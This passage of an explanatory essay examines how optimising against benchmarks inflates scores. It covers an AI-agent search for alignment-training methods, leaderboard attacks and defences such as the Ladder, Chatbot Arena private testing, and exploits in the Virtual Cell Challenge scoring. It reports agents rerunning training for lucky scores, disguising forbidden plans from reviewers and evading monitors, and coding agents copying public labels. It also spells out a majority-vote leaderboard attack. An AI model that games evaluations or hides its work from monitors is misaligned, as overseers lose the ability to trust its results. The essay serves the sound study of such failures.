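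The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked access to the held-out data. Before each training run, the agents had to write a short paper describing the method. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data sources, and another checked whether the paper described the code accurately. The evaluator scored only code that the monitors had approved.

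#### What the held-out tests and the audit found

For all ten failures, the method with the highest score on the optimised benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. For the remaining tests, the team chose the leading method with the best held-out result. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the bad behaviour in almost every case in the Petri audits, which lasted up to five turns.

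Chen and colleagues treat the Petri audit as the real test because they used the held-out benchmark to choose a method but selected nothing by its Petri result. They also found that Petri results improved as scores on the optimised benchmarks rose. A validation needs this kind of agreement because it covers candidates from the search itself and the range of scores the search reached. Using several benchmarks seems to have been important, since the result did not generalise when the agents optimised only one.

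The audit also revealed differences that did not appear in the optimised score. In two extra experiments, the agents could try only methods that an AI judge considered sufficiently new. The results matched or beat those of the ordinary runs on the optimised benchmarks. In the Petri audit, the new method was much better at reducing power seeking but worse at reducing sycophancy.

#### A capability check that misses large losses

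The capability check was the weakest part of the design. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval on one of the three tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a method could lose about 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass.

Scores on the instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, and five of them lost 9.5 to 12 points. Each of these methods still passed, because the check fails a method only when two intervals don't overlap. This rule is lenient. It requires a gap about 1.4 times as large as an ordinary test of the difference between two equally precise scores would. An ordinary test would have detected losses of roughly 8 to 9 points, so it would probably have rejected the five methods that lost at least 9.5. Chen and colleagues say that their check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that capability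 is unchanged. The check also covers only three abilities, so losses elsewhere could go unnoticed.

#### Cheating by the agents

After each run, another monitor searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every suspicious case. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Some attempts involved more than one kind:

- In 26 attempts, the agent trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described the process as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
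- In ten, it made training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to avoid detection by the monitor.
- In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

Only one of these attempts reached the top three for its failure, and it was a repeat of a method that already worked, which scored well by luck. None became a reported method. Repeating a run to get a lucky score deliberately exploits the optimizer's curse, and neither secret test questions nor code checks prevent it. Scoring the winner again on fresh questions would remove most of the advantage.

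Luck can inflate a search's best score even when the search doesn't exploit the proxy. Chen and colleagues note that each winning score was the best of about 150 noisy results and is therefore probably too high. This matters when they compare the agents' methods with ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who could not revise their proposals after seeing a score. It matters less for the Petri results, which were not used to choose the winners.

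The 2.4% is probably a minimum, because the monitor may have missed some cheating. Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that a more determined agent could manipulate evaluations or tamper with the scoring. Related models did much of the checking. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the work of agents running on the same model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge in the Petri audits. If these models share a blind spot, several checks could miss the same fault, just as control predictors of the same design can share an error about a molecule.

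#### When an audit becomes the proxy

In another experiment, the team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. This time, the search maximised the Petri score itself. The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

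The team rejected any solution that made one of the ten failures significantly worse, made the model more aware of being tested, or made it refuse harmless requests more often. These rules block some obvious ways to raise the score without improving behaviour. But Petri was no longer an independent check, because the search had selected for high Petri scores. Confirming the improvement would require a test that the search had not used.

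## How random guesses can climb a public leaderboard

A hidden test can lose its value even if nobody sees the answers. Many competitions have a leaderboard that ranks entrants by score and updates after every submission. Each new score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and an entrant who makes enough submissions can combine this information to get a high score without learning anything about the problem.

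### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle has hosted machine-learning competitions since 2010. It gives entrants training examples with labels (the right answers) and test examples without them. Entrants submit a prediction for every test example. Kaggle immediately scores the predictions for part of the test set and shows the result on a public leaderboard. The scores on the rest form a private leaderboard, which Kaggle keeps secret until the competition ends and then uses to decide who wins. Entrants don't know which test examples count toward which leaderboard.

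Entrants can overfit the public part of the test data by using its scores to design later entries. In Kaggle's Higgs boson challenge, a particle physics contest with nearly 2,000 participants, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score.

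The leak grows as long as organisers reuse a test. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the data. This is a slightly stronger version of it, for a contest with yes-or-no labels:

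1. The attacker submits k lists of random answers and notes their public scores.
2. The attacker reverses every answer in each list that scored below 50%. A list that got 49% right now gets 51% right, and there is no need to submit it again.
3. For each test example, the attacker takes the majority answer across the k lists, and submits the result.

Suppose the public leaderboard uses n labels. A random list gets half of them right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 0.79 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Reversing the poor lists turns every deviation into a gain. In a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. After the reversals, the average accuracy of a list is therefore

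1/2 + 0.8 × 1/(2√n) = 1/2 + 0.4/√n

which is 50.63% for 4,000 labels.

The majority vote combines these tiny advantages. For any one label, the number of correct votes averages k/2 + 0.4k/√n, with a standard deviation of about √k/2. The majority is right if more than k/2 votes are correct. The average is above that threshold by 0.4k/√n votes, or 0.8 × √(k/n) standard deviations, so

public accuracy ≈ Φ(0.8 × √(k/n))

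where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below z. With 400 submissions and 4,000 labels, an average of 202.5 of the 400 votes are correct, with a standard deviation of 10, and the public accuracy is about 60%. On the private labels it stays at about 50%, because the public scores contain no information about them.

The table compares the majority vote with simply keeping the random list that has the highest score, again for 4,000 public labels.

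| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Either one on private labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 69.3% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.8% | 78.8% | 50% |

Keeping the best list is best-of-n, which raises the score only a little because it relies on luck alone. The majority vote does much better because it uses information from every score. In Blum and Hardt's version, the attacker discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them. That leaves about half as many votes, so 400 submissions give a score of about 57%.

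Rounding the scores doesn't prevent the attack unless it is very coarse. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle rounded to 0.001 of a percentage point. It mainly protected the public leaderboard by limiting how often entrants could submit, and the Virtual Cell Challenge, described below, also has a daily limit. The private leaderboard protects the final result. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends that any contest likewise rank entrants only on examples that never contributed to a reported score.

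### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and an entrant's best score is 70%. If the next entry scores 70.6%, the leaderboard still shows 70%. If it scores 72.3%, the leaderboard shows 72%, because the Ladder also rounds scores to a multiple of the margin. An attacker can't tell whether an unsuccessful entry was slightly better than the previous best or much worse, so most lists of random guesses reveal very little.

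The proof that this works counts the possible histories of feedback. With a margin of one point, a score can improve only about 100 times, and between improvements the entrant sees the same number again. This limits how many different entries the feedback could lead to, so a large enough test set will give accurate scores for all of them. With a suitable margin, the error in the best score is at most proportional to

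(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

whereas on an ordinary leaderboard, the attack produces an error that grows with √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than some multiple of √(log k / n).

The Ladder's guarantee is loose for small contests. For 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula with the best possible margin only ensures, with 95% confidence, that the error is below about 21 percentage points, whereas the attack adds only 10 points. The bound's advantage is that it hardly grows with more submissions. In simulated attacks on 4,000 labels, the Ladder performed far better than its guarantee. The attacker's final score was no more inflated than the best single random list would be, even though Blum and Hardt had adapted the attack to the Ladder.

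The drawback of this protection is that the Ladder also hides small but real improvements by honest entrants. The version in the simulations sets the margin automatically at s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between the two entries' errors. If two entries disagree on 5% of 4,000 examples, the margin is about 0.35 points, and an entrant with a smaller improvement gets no sign of progress. The drawback seems modest in practice. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the order of the top ten changed only slightly.

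The guarantee for each entrant assumes that nobody has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports another weakness that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a leaderboard with a similar margin, where AI agents compete on open mathematical problems. An entry must beat the leader by a minimum amount, mainly so that trivial changes and rounding differences can't decide first place.

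In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a more general method called the *reusable holdout*. For each question, it returns the training-data result if the held-out result is close, and otherwise returns the held-out result with random noise added. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) applies this line of research to automated search, where a language model's search loop repeatedly reuses the test, as an analyst would.

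### Little overfitting in ordinary contests

The attack shows what an entrant could do, but most entrants are trying to solve the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) measured how much entrants overfit in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The study compared public scores with private scores, which can stand in for results on fresh data because Kaggle reveals them only after a contest ends.

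The study's most detailed analysis covered the 34 contests scored by accuracy. Across all submissions, public and private accuracy rose together in every contest but one, where the organisers had not split the test data at random. Among the top 10% of submissions, two more contests had large gaps between the two accuracies. One used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other had only 90 public test examples. In the rest, the gaps were typically less than about one percentage point.

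Entrants in the speech recognition contest made 24,263 submissions against only 3,171 public examples, yet the top entries did slightly better on the private data than on the public data. In an insurance contest with a similar number of submissions, the top entries' public scores were about one point too high.

A stricter test compared the gaps between public and private scores with those that random splits of the test data would produce. Many were larger than chance would explain, especially among the top entries, so some overfitting probably occurred. But some test sets had over 100,000 examples, so even gaps too small to matter could be statistically significant. A later review, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), also finds that public and private scores generally move together.

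Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting reuse of a test set makes results more reliable. Their data can't settle this because Kaggle already limited submissions. Entrants also had little reason to attack the public leaderboard, since the private one decided the prizes. The findings are reassuring about honest work under those rules, but they don't show that a leaderboard would be safe if the public score earned money.

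Blum and Hardt suggest one reason for the lack of overfitting. People who act only on clear improvements over their previous best are in effect using the Ladder, even if the leaderboard shows them every score.

### Leaderboards with several scores

That explanation is weaker for benchmarks that report many scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that an entry with a mediocre average may still be the best for someone who cares mostly about one or two tasks. More entries then count as improvements, and each one reveals something about the test. For a fixed number of criteria, they prove that the required test size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the test size has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

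They tested this on stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule that sent each question to one of two models. The attacker combined the rules by majority vote, much as Blum and Hardt did with random answers, and made 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. A false winner is a combination that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

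| Benchmark | False winners, task scores shown | False winners, only new overall records shown |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM | 100% | 61% |

The task scores made the attack much more effective, even though they appeared only for entries that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task. Showing only new overall records, with no minimum margin, was also unsafe on three of the four benchmarks. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development causes the same problem.

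### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a popular leaderboard for language models that has no hidden labels to leak. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use for pairs of answers. But the optimizer's curse still applies if a company privately tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result.

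Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies did test many versions. They counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

To measure the benefit, the team entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The team also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

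LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputes these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions, the identical models' scores were within the margin of error, and every company is allowed to test privately. It estimates the gain from selection at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in.

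The two sides disagree less about luck than they seem to. The identical models' scores had margins of error of about 20 points. If those are 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes would shrink both the margins and this bias.

New votes don't remove the advantage of a version that really appeals more to Arena's voters. LMArena considers selecting such versions useful because it helps companies find their best models. Singh's team worries that it rewards tailoring models to the leaderboard. When they trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with real voters.

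Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every private result and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, includes neither rule. It lets every company test several versions and receive the results privately. But if a model was tested before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes serve as a held-out test, which should remove most of the benefit of luck.

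### AI agents and repeated submissions

AI agents can submit entries much faster than people, but they don't necessarily overfit more. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude develop models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. Some agents saw the exact score of each model on a validation set, which is data used to compare models during development. Others learned only whether each model beat the previous best. The second group did as well as the first or better.

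This restricted feedback also gives a much tighter guarantee than the original Ladder's. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are only about 14 million possible feedback histories up to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, the best model's measured accuracy is therefore within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence.

The agents behaved very differently when they could access the validation data and were told to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result.

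Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, found similar behaviour in 13 coding agents on 34 tasks adapted mostly from Kaggle. The labels for the public score were in the agents' files, and a simulated user kept asking for a higher score. In 403 of 1,326 runs, the agents exploited those labels, mostly by copying them or training on them. Agents that did better on private data tended to exploit the public labels more often. In a follow-up experiment, an explicit instruction not to exploit the labels cut the share of runs with exploits from 100% to 8.3%. These results are a strong reason to keep labels out of agents' reach, but because the agents could read the labels directly, the experiments didn't test whether they would work out hidden labels from scores alone.

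Competitions for AI agents can also have large gaps between public and private scores. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that two high-scoring entries in an industrial maintenance competition lost 18 and 26 points on the private test, and attributes the drops to overfitting. But the top public score was 72.73%, which matches 8 correct answers out of 11. If the public test was that small, an 18-point drop amounts to two tasks and could easily be chance.

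Faster experiments also give organisers more to check. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a coding contest in which many participants used AI agents. The agents made experiments easier to run and helped more people take part, but made it harder to review entries, credit the right people and score the results. OpenAI independently reproduced every entry on the contest's record leaderboard.

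## The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Virtual Cell Challenge is a yearly biology contest with a first prize of $100,000. In 2025, its first year, its main weakness was the scoring formula rather than a leak of hidden answers, so an exploit could work as well on the final test as on the public leaderboard. The organisers redesigned the contest for 2026.

### Predicting the effects of silencing a gene

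A gene is active when the cell copies it into RNA, so counting the copies shows how active it is. In a Perturb-seq experiment, biologists silence one gene in each cell and then count the RNA copies of every gene. Silencing one gene often changes the activity of others, and entrants had to predict these changes.

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, organises the Virtual Cell Challenge. For the first contest, Arc Institute (2025) silenced 300 genes, one at a time, in about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells in total. Entrants received the results for 150 genes as training data. Another 50 genes were used for the public leaderboard and the last 100 for the final test, according to *How did we get a regression model to the top* by Turbine, the company whose team came 15th. The prizes were $100,000, $50,000 and $25,000, partly in cloud computing credits.

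Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the goal as a model that captures biology accurately enough to be useful, for example to screen thousands of possible experiments on a computer and run only the most promising ones in the lab. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions, and over 300 entered the final.

### Three measures and a floor at zero

Two of the three measures used averages. For each silenced gene, the scoring program averaged the cells in which that gene was silenced and subtracted the average of *control cells*, in which no gene was silenced. The result, called the *effect* of the silencing, is a list of about 18,000 numbers, one per gene.

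- *Mean absolute error* (MAE) was the average size of the prediction's error across all the genes.
- The *perturbation discrimination score* (PDS) measured whether a predicted effect was closer to the true effect of silencing the same gene than to the true effects of silencing other genes. It is roughly the share of the other true effects that are farther away, so random guesses score about 0.5.
- The *differential expression score* (DES) used the individual cells. A statistical test picked out the genes whose activity had clearly changed, and the score was the share of these genes that the prediction also identified.

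The challenge included PDS because most genes barely change when another gene is silenced. A model that predicts the same average response whichever gene is silenced can therefore have a small error but be useless for telling one gene's effect from another's. Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that an earlier benchmark, PerturbBench, introduced PDS to detect such models.

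The contest compared each measure with a baseline that always predicted the average effect from the training data. The baseline values were 0.514 for PDS, 0.106 for DES and 0.027 for MAE, according to lcmchris, in *A little foray into the virtual cell challenge*, one of several accounts by entrants. The scaled scores were

for PDS and DES: (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

for MAE: (baseline − error) / baseline

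Any negative result became zero, and the overall score was the average of the three.

This scaling made PDS the most valuable measure to improve. An increase of 0.1 in PDS added 0.21 to its scaled score, while the same increase in DES added 0.11. DES also had a low practical ceiling. LaPierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, split the real cells for each silenced gene in half and scored one half as a prediction of the other. The DES was about 39%, because the test also picked out many genes with almost no activity, whose apparent changes were noise. Even a repeat of the experiment would have earned only about a third of the available credit for DES.

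### Multiplying every prediction by 100

PDS measured closeness by L1 distance, which adds up the differences between two effects gene by gene. Suppose the predicted change for one gene is p, the true change is t, and an entrant multiplies the prediction by a large number c. Once c × |p| is at least as large as |t|, the difference is

|c × p − t| = c × |p| − sign(p) × t

where sign(p) is 1 for a predicted rise and −1 for a predicted fall. Adding this up over all genes gives

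distance = c × Σ|p| − Σ sign(p) × t

The first sum is the same for every true effect the prediction is compared with, so it doesn't affect how the true effects are ranked. The ranking depends only on the second sum, which uses only the signs of the prediction. A true effect therefore counts as close if its large changes go in the predicted directions.

A two-gene example shows how this affects a score. Suppose the true effect of silencing gene A is (2, 1), the true effect of silencing gene B is (0.4, −0.5), and a model predicts (0.3, 0.1) for A.

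| Prediction for A | Distance to A | Distance to B | Mean absolute error against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given: (0.3, 0.1) | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Multiplied by 10: (3, 1) | 1.0 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Multiplied by 100: (30, 10) | 37.0 | 40.1 | 18.5 |

Before scaling, the prediction is closer to B than to A, so it fails to identify A. Multiplying it by 10 fixes this and makes it more accurate, because the model had the directions right but the changes much too small. Multiplying by 100 makes the prediction absurd, but it is still closer to A by the same 3.1. PDS therefore penalised predictions that were too small but gave entrants no reason to stop enlarging them.

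The derivation comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*. They tested it by using effects measured in a different cell line, K562, as predictions for the contest's stem cells. For 115 silenced genes, PDS was barely above 0.5 with L1 distance and almost 0.8 with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two effects and ignores their size. When they multiplied the predictions by increasingly large numbers, the L1 score rose sharply and then levelled off.

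Giving each prediction the same total size as the true effect did not help, and the L1 version stayed close to 0.5. This is because a small effect is fairly close to everything. For example, if a prediction and its true effect both have length 1 and point 70 degrees apart, the straight-line distance between them is 1.15. An unrelated effect of length 0.5, at a right angle to the prediction, is only 1.12 away and so ranks as closer.

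Liu and colleagues call scaling a built-in property of such distances rather than a hack. They argue that a discrimination score should ignore effect size, because the measured size depends on how well the silencing worked and how the data were processed. Two common ways of processing the contest's data gave effects with similar directions but very different sizes.

This is a good argument for a different measure, and the K562 test shows that scaling can reveal information that the unscaled score missed. But scaling adds no information about the cell and can make the predicted gene activity very inaccurate, so it is an exploit in the sense used here. Liu's team had also used scaling in the contest, where they came third, choosing the factor by testing different values on the training data.

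### Why a huge error cost nothing

Multiplying a prediction by 100 usually makes its error enormous, but MAE did not prevent this because every error above the baseline scored zero, however large. The baseline was hard to beat because cautious predictions have small errors and much of the variation between genes is noise. Almost all the models did worse than the baseline, so most teams could make their errors larger without lowering their MAE score.

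According to LaPierre, the winning entry's error was more than 37 times the baseline, the smallest error in the top ten. Without the floor at zero, its scaled MAE would have been below −36, and its average would have been below −11 even with perfect scores on the other two measures. LaPierre calculates that all of the top 50 entries would have had negative scores without the floor, and considers the floor the contest's biggest mistake. Without the floor, entrants would have had to balance accurate predictions against distinctive ones.

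In a message that lcmchris quotes, the organisers justified the floor by explaining that models below the baseline on one measure "may still outperform on other metrics". They acknowledged the downside but thought MAE could still separate the entries if someone found a way to improve it. With only a mild penalty, a model that was good at telling effects apart might indeed have been worth rewarding. The floor protects such a model, but it protects a model with unlimited errors just as much.

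### Other exploits that entrants described

Some leading entrants were open about what they were doing and named their models "Leaderboard Hacker" and "Hackathon Champion". In the contest's last weeks, entrants reported on its chat forum that simple transformations of the data could multiply their scores. gmdbioinformatics (2025) reports in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that transformed random data sometimes scored higher than the top models.

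*Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, by Chu, gives the most detailed account. Chu and two classmates started with ideas from biology but noticed that the contest data revealed more than intended. For every gene to be predicted, the organisers told entrants how many cells the experiment had measured and how many RNA molecules a typical cell contained. Both numbers tend to change when silencing a gene harms the cell. For each of these genes, the team found the training gene with the most similar numbers and used its cells as the prediction. This method scored 9.4 out of 100, or 5.8 after the organisers fixed the PDS code, which had ignored whether changes were rises or falls.

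The next exploit used a pattern in DES. The statistical test often picked out genes that are very active in any cell, and some genes were picked out for about 100 of the 150 training genes. The team estimated how many genes would change and listed that many of the most active ones. This raised DES to 0.239, more than twice the baseline, but the overall score was only 5.3 because PDS did not improve.

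Other teams reached a similar result by submitting control cells as raw counts and predicted cells as logarithms. The two sets of numbers were so different that every gene seemed to have changed. When a prediction had too many changed genes, DES considered only those with the largest changes. Logarithms shrink large numbers the most, so the genes with the largest changes were again the most active ones.

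The organisers updated the scoring program to reject such mismatches, but Chu found a way around the update. Entrants supplied their own control cells, so they could set every control value close to zero and submit the normal average for every silenced gene. This made the most active genes seem to have risen the most. Chu thought of this too late to try it on the leaderboard, but on the training data it gave a DES of 0.32 and an overall score of 10.2, without harming PDS or MAE. The scorer relied on information that the candidate controlled, as in the cloud routing task, where programs supplied false network data.

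One of the team's early methods replaced each gene with the training gene that had the most similar name, such as ZNF204 for ZNF108, and used the control cells if no name was close. It scored 4.78, while two methods based on known gene functions scored 4.46 and 3.40. These results predate the PDS fix, so the differences may not mean much. Similar names can also indicate related genes, so the method was not completely arbitrary.

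### How much biology the winners needed

Arc Institute accepts that PDS depended on scale, but says teams still had to capture real biological signals, not just understand the measures, to do well on DES and reach the top.

The derivation above supports this for PDS. Scaling doesn't change the signs, and a prediction with random signs would still score about 0.5, so a high score requires knowing which genes rise and which fall. The defence is weaker for DES, the measure that Arc mentions. Chu's last trick was to make the same prediction for every silenced gene. It scored 0.32, not far below the 0.39 that LaPierre got by comparing real cells with each other.

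The winning teams used biology but also paid attention to how they were scored. The winners, from the company BioMap Research, used a model trained on single cells, information about proteins and public experiments. They also gave their model the average activity of each gene and how often it had changed in the training data, the regularity that Chu's team exploited. They reported that AI alone did not consistently beat simple statistics on DES and MAE. The runner-up focused on PDS after noticing that it counted about twice as much as DES. Chu judged that the winning methods all relied on some biology but made no attempt to get the sizes of the effects right.

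Much simpler models also did well. LaPierre came 38th with a form of ridge regression, a standard statistical method, based on which genes had similar effects in earlier experiments. It beat every more complex model LaPierre had tried. Turbine came 15th, also with a regression model, which used a few closely related public datasets that had taken weeks to clean.

Turbine defends the measures as a reasonable first attempt that captured different aspects of a prediction. It argues that no single measure can suit every purpose, and that a virtual cell is best tested on the outcome someone cares about, such as whether the cells survive. LaPierre also wants measures of what happens to the cell as a whole, since a change in one gene's activity may not affect the cell. By this reasoning, even a perfect prediction of gene activity would be a proxy for what happens to the cell.

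### A second prize instead of new rules

The organisers noticed during the contest that MAE no longer affected the leaderboard. They thought changing the scoring drastically at that point would be unfair, so they kept the original prizes and added a Generalist Prize, also worth $100,000. It used the three original measures and four others, including correlations between predicted and real changes. The organisers took the 50 final entries with the highest original scores, ranked them on each of the seven measures, and gave the prize to the entry with the best average rank.

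A team from Altos Labs, a company that studies ageing, won the challenge. The team trained its model on about seven million cells to predict the responses of individual cells instead of averages.

Ranking the entries removed the floor, since a smaller error now always meant a better rank on MAE. But it only compared the finalists with one another. If LaPierre's calculation covers the same 50 entries, even the Generalist winner would have scored below zero on the original measures without the floor. A team that focused on accurate sizes and neglected PDS might also have failed to reach the top 50. Turbine found that one of the additional measures gave unexpectedly high scores to models that predicted only averages. Still, entrants had less opportunity to design their models around the prize, because the organisers introduced it late in the contest.

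### New cells and new measures in 2026

The second contest changed both the task and the score. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that a narrow scoring function "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology". Entrants now had to predict the effects of silencing genes in six cell lines from different tissues. For each line, they received only untreated control cells and a list of genes. They had no training set but could use any data from other cells. The leaderboard used three of the lines, and the final test used the other three. The top three prizes stayed the same.

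The new score was the average of six measures, which Arc Institute's *cell_eval2*, the official scoring package, defines.

| Measure | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | Whether a predicted effect is closest to its own true effect, by cosine similarity |
| Squared error | How far the average prediction is from the real average, after a correction for sampling noise |
| Direction fidelity | Whether the predicted rises and falls are right |
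| Direction reach | How far down the list of genes the directions stay right |
| Overlap | Whether the prediction and the experiment pick out the same changed genes |
| Fold-change error | How accurate the predicted sizes are for genes that really change |

On each measure, 0 is the result of predicting the average response for every gene, and 1 is the result of repeating the real experiment:

scaled score = (result − baseline) / (replicate − baseline)

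Using a replicate fixes the problem LaPierre found with DES, where noise made a perfect score unattainable in practice. A score of 1 now means a prediction is about as good as a second experiment.

Cosine similarity removes the reward for scaling. In the two-gene example, multiplying the prediction by 100 leaves its cosine similarity at 0.99 with A and 0.35 with B. The package also describes comparison with the entrant's own control cells as old behaviour, which a compatibility mode restores, so Chu's trick with near-zero control cells should no longer work.

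The one remaining floor was in the squared error, which still scored 0 for any error above a fixed threshold. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, their account of one entry. The floor mattered less than in 2025, because the fold-change error also measured size, but it caused difficulties for their search.

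Teams could make two validation submissions a day, or about 126 between the opening on 20 August and the release of the final test on 22 October. The final test scored each team's last entry only once. It used different cell lines, so overfitting to the leaderboard would help a team little in the final.

### Predictions too similar from one cell type to another

A laboratory at the gene-sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and a team from the drug company Xaira Therapeutics came third with 0.3263. These figures are from DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a press report that also describes Arc's analysis of the results.

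The leading teams all started from experimental results in other cells and adjusted them to the new cells. Of the 300 genes in the test, a public experiment on K562 cells covered 277, and data from two other lines covered 298. Illumina (2026) credits its own Billion Cell Atlas, which covers more than 200 cell lines, while FlowState combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies.

Arc's analysis found that the models had learned what cell types have in common but little of what makes each one different. For the ten best models on the validation lines, the predicted effects of silencing the same gene in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 in the real experiments. David Burke of Arc said that the models do not yet add much to a measurement taken from another cell line.

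This is a limitation of the score as well as of the models. A score of 0 corresponds to predicting the same average response for every gene, so a team gets credit for copying each gene's effect from another cell type. That copying is useful, but the purpose of the redesign was to predict what is specific to a new cell. A second baseline, using the best available measurement from another cell line, would show how much a model adds beyond copying.

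The leaders also predicted too many changes. Silencing a gene in the validation lines typically clearly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500 and Xaira's 122 to 136. If 30 genes really change and a model lists 500, at most 6% of the genes on either list can be on both. An entry could win despite a serious error on one measure, because each measure was only a sixth of the score.

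Among the 638 teams with both scores, validation and final results agreed fairly well. The order changed more within the top 20, where FlowState rose from fifth to second and Xaira's team dropped from second to third. Close ranks also depended on how teams generated the individual cells they had to submit. Arc found that different methods, applied to the same average prediction, could change the score by 0.004, while the gap between third and fourth place was about 0.002.

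### A month of automated search with a changing proxy

Two submissions a day were far too few for an automated search, so Wang and colleagues built their own proxy for the official grader. In their system, PRAXIST-RA, AI agents proposed, programmed and tested prediction methods, while a researcher with little experience of virtual cells guided them through short messages. Over 34 days, the system ran 4,550 local experiments and made 47 official submissions.

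In each version of the local proxy, the system kept some public cell lines out of the training data to stand in for new ones, predicted their responses, and scored the predictions with a copy of the official measures. Whenever local and official results disagreed, the agents looked for the cause and revised the proxy.

| Cells used by the local proxy | In use from | Correlation with official score |
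|---|---|---|
| Two cancer lines similar to the training data | Before the search | 0.24 |
| Stem cells from the 2025 contest | Day 1 | 0.79 |
| The same cells with some RNA counts removed | Day 17 | 0.88 |
| Nine lines in turn, to imitate the final test | The last week | 0.76 |

The first version was too easy. Its cells were close to the training data, and all the genes silenced in them had strong effects, so it overstated the official score. The second version used cells unlike any in the training data, as the contest did.

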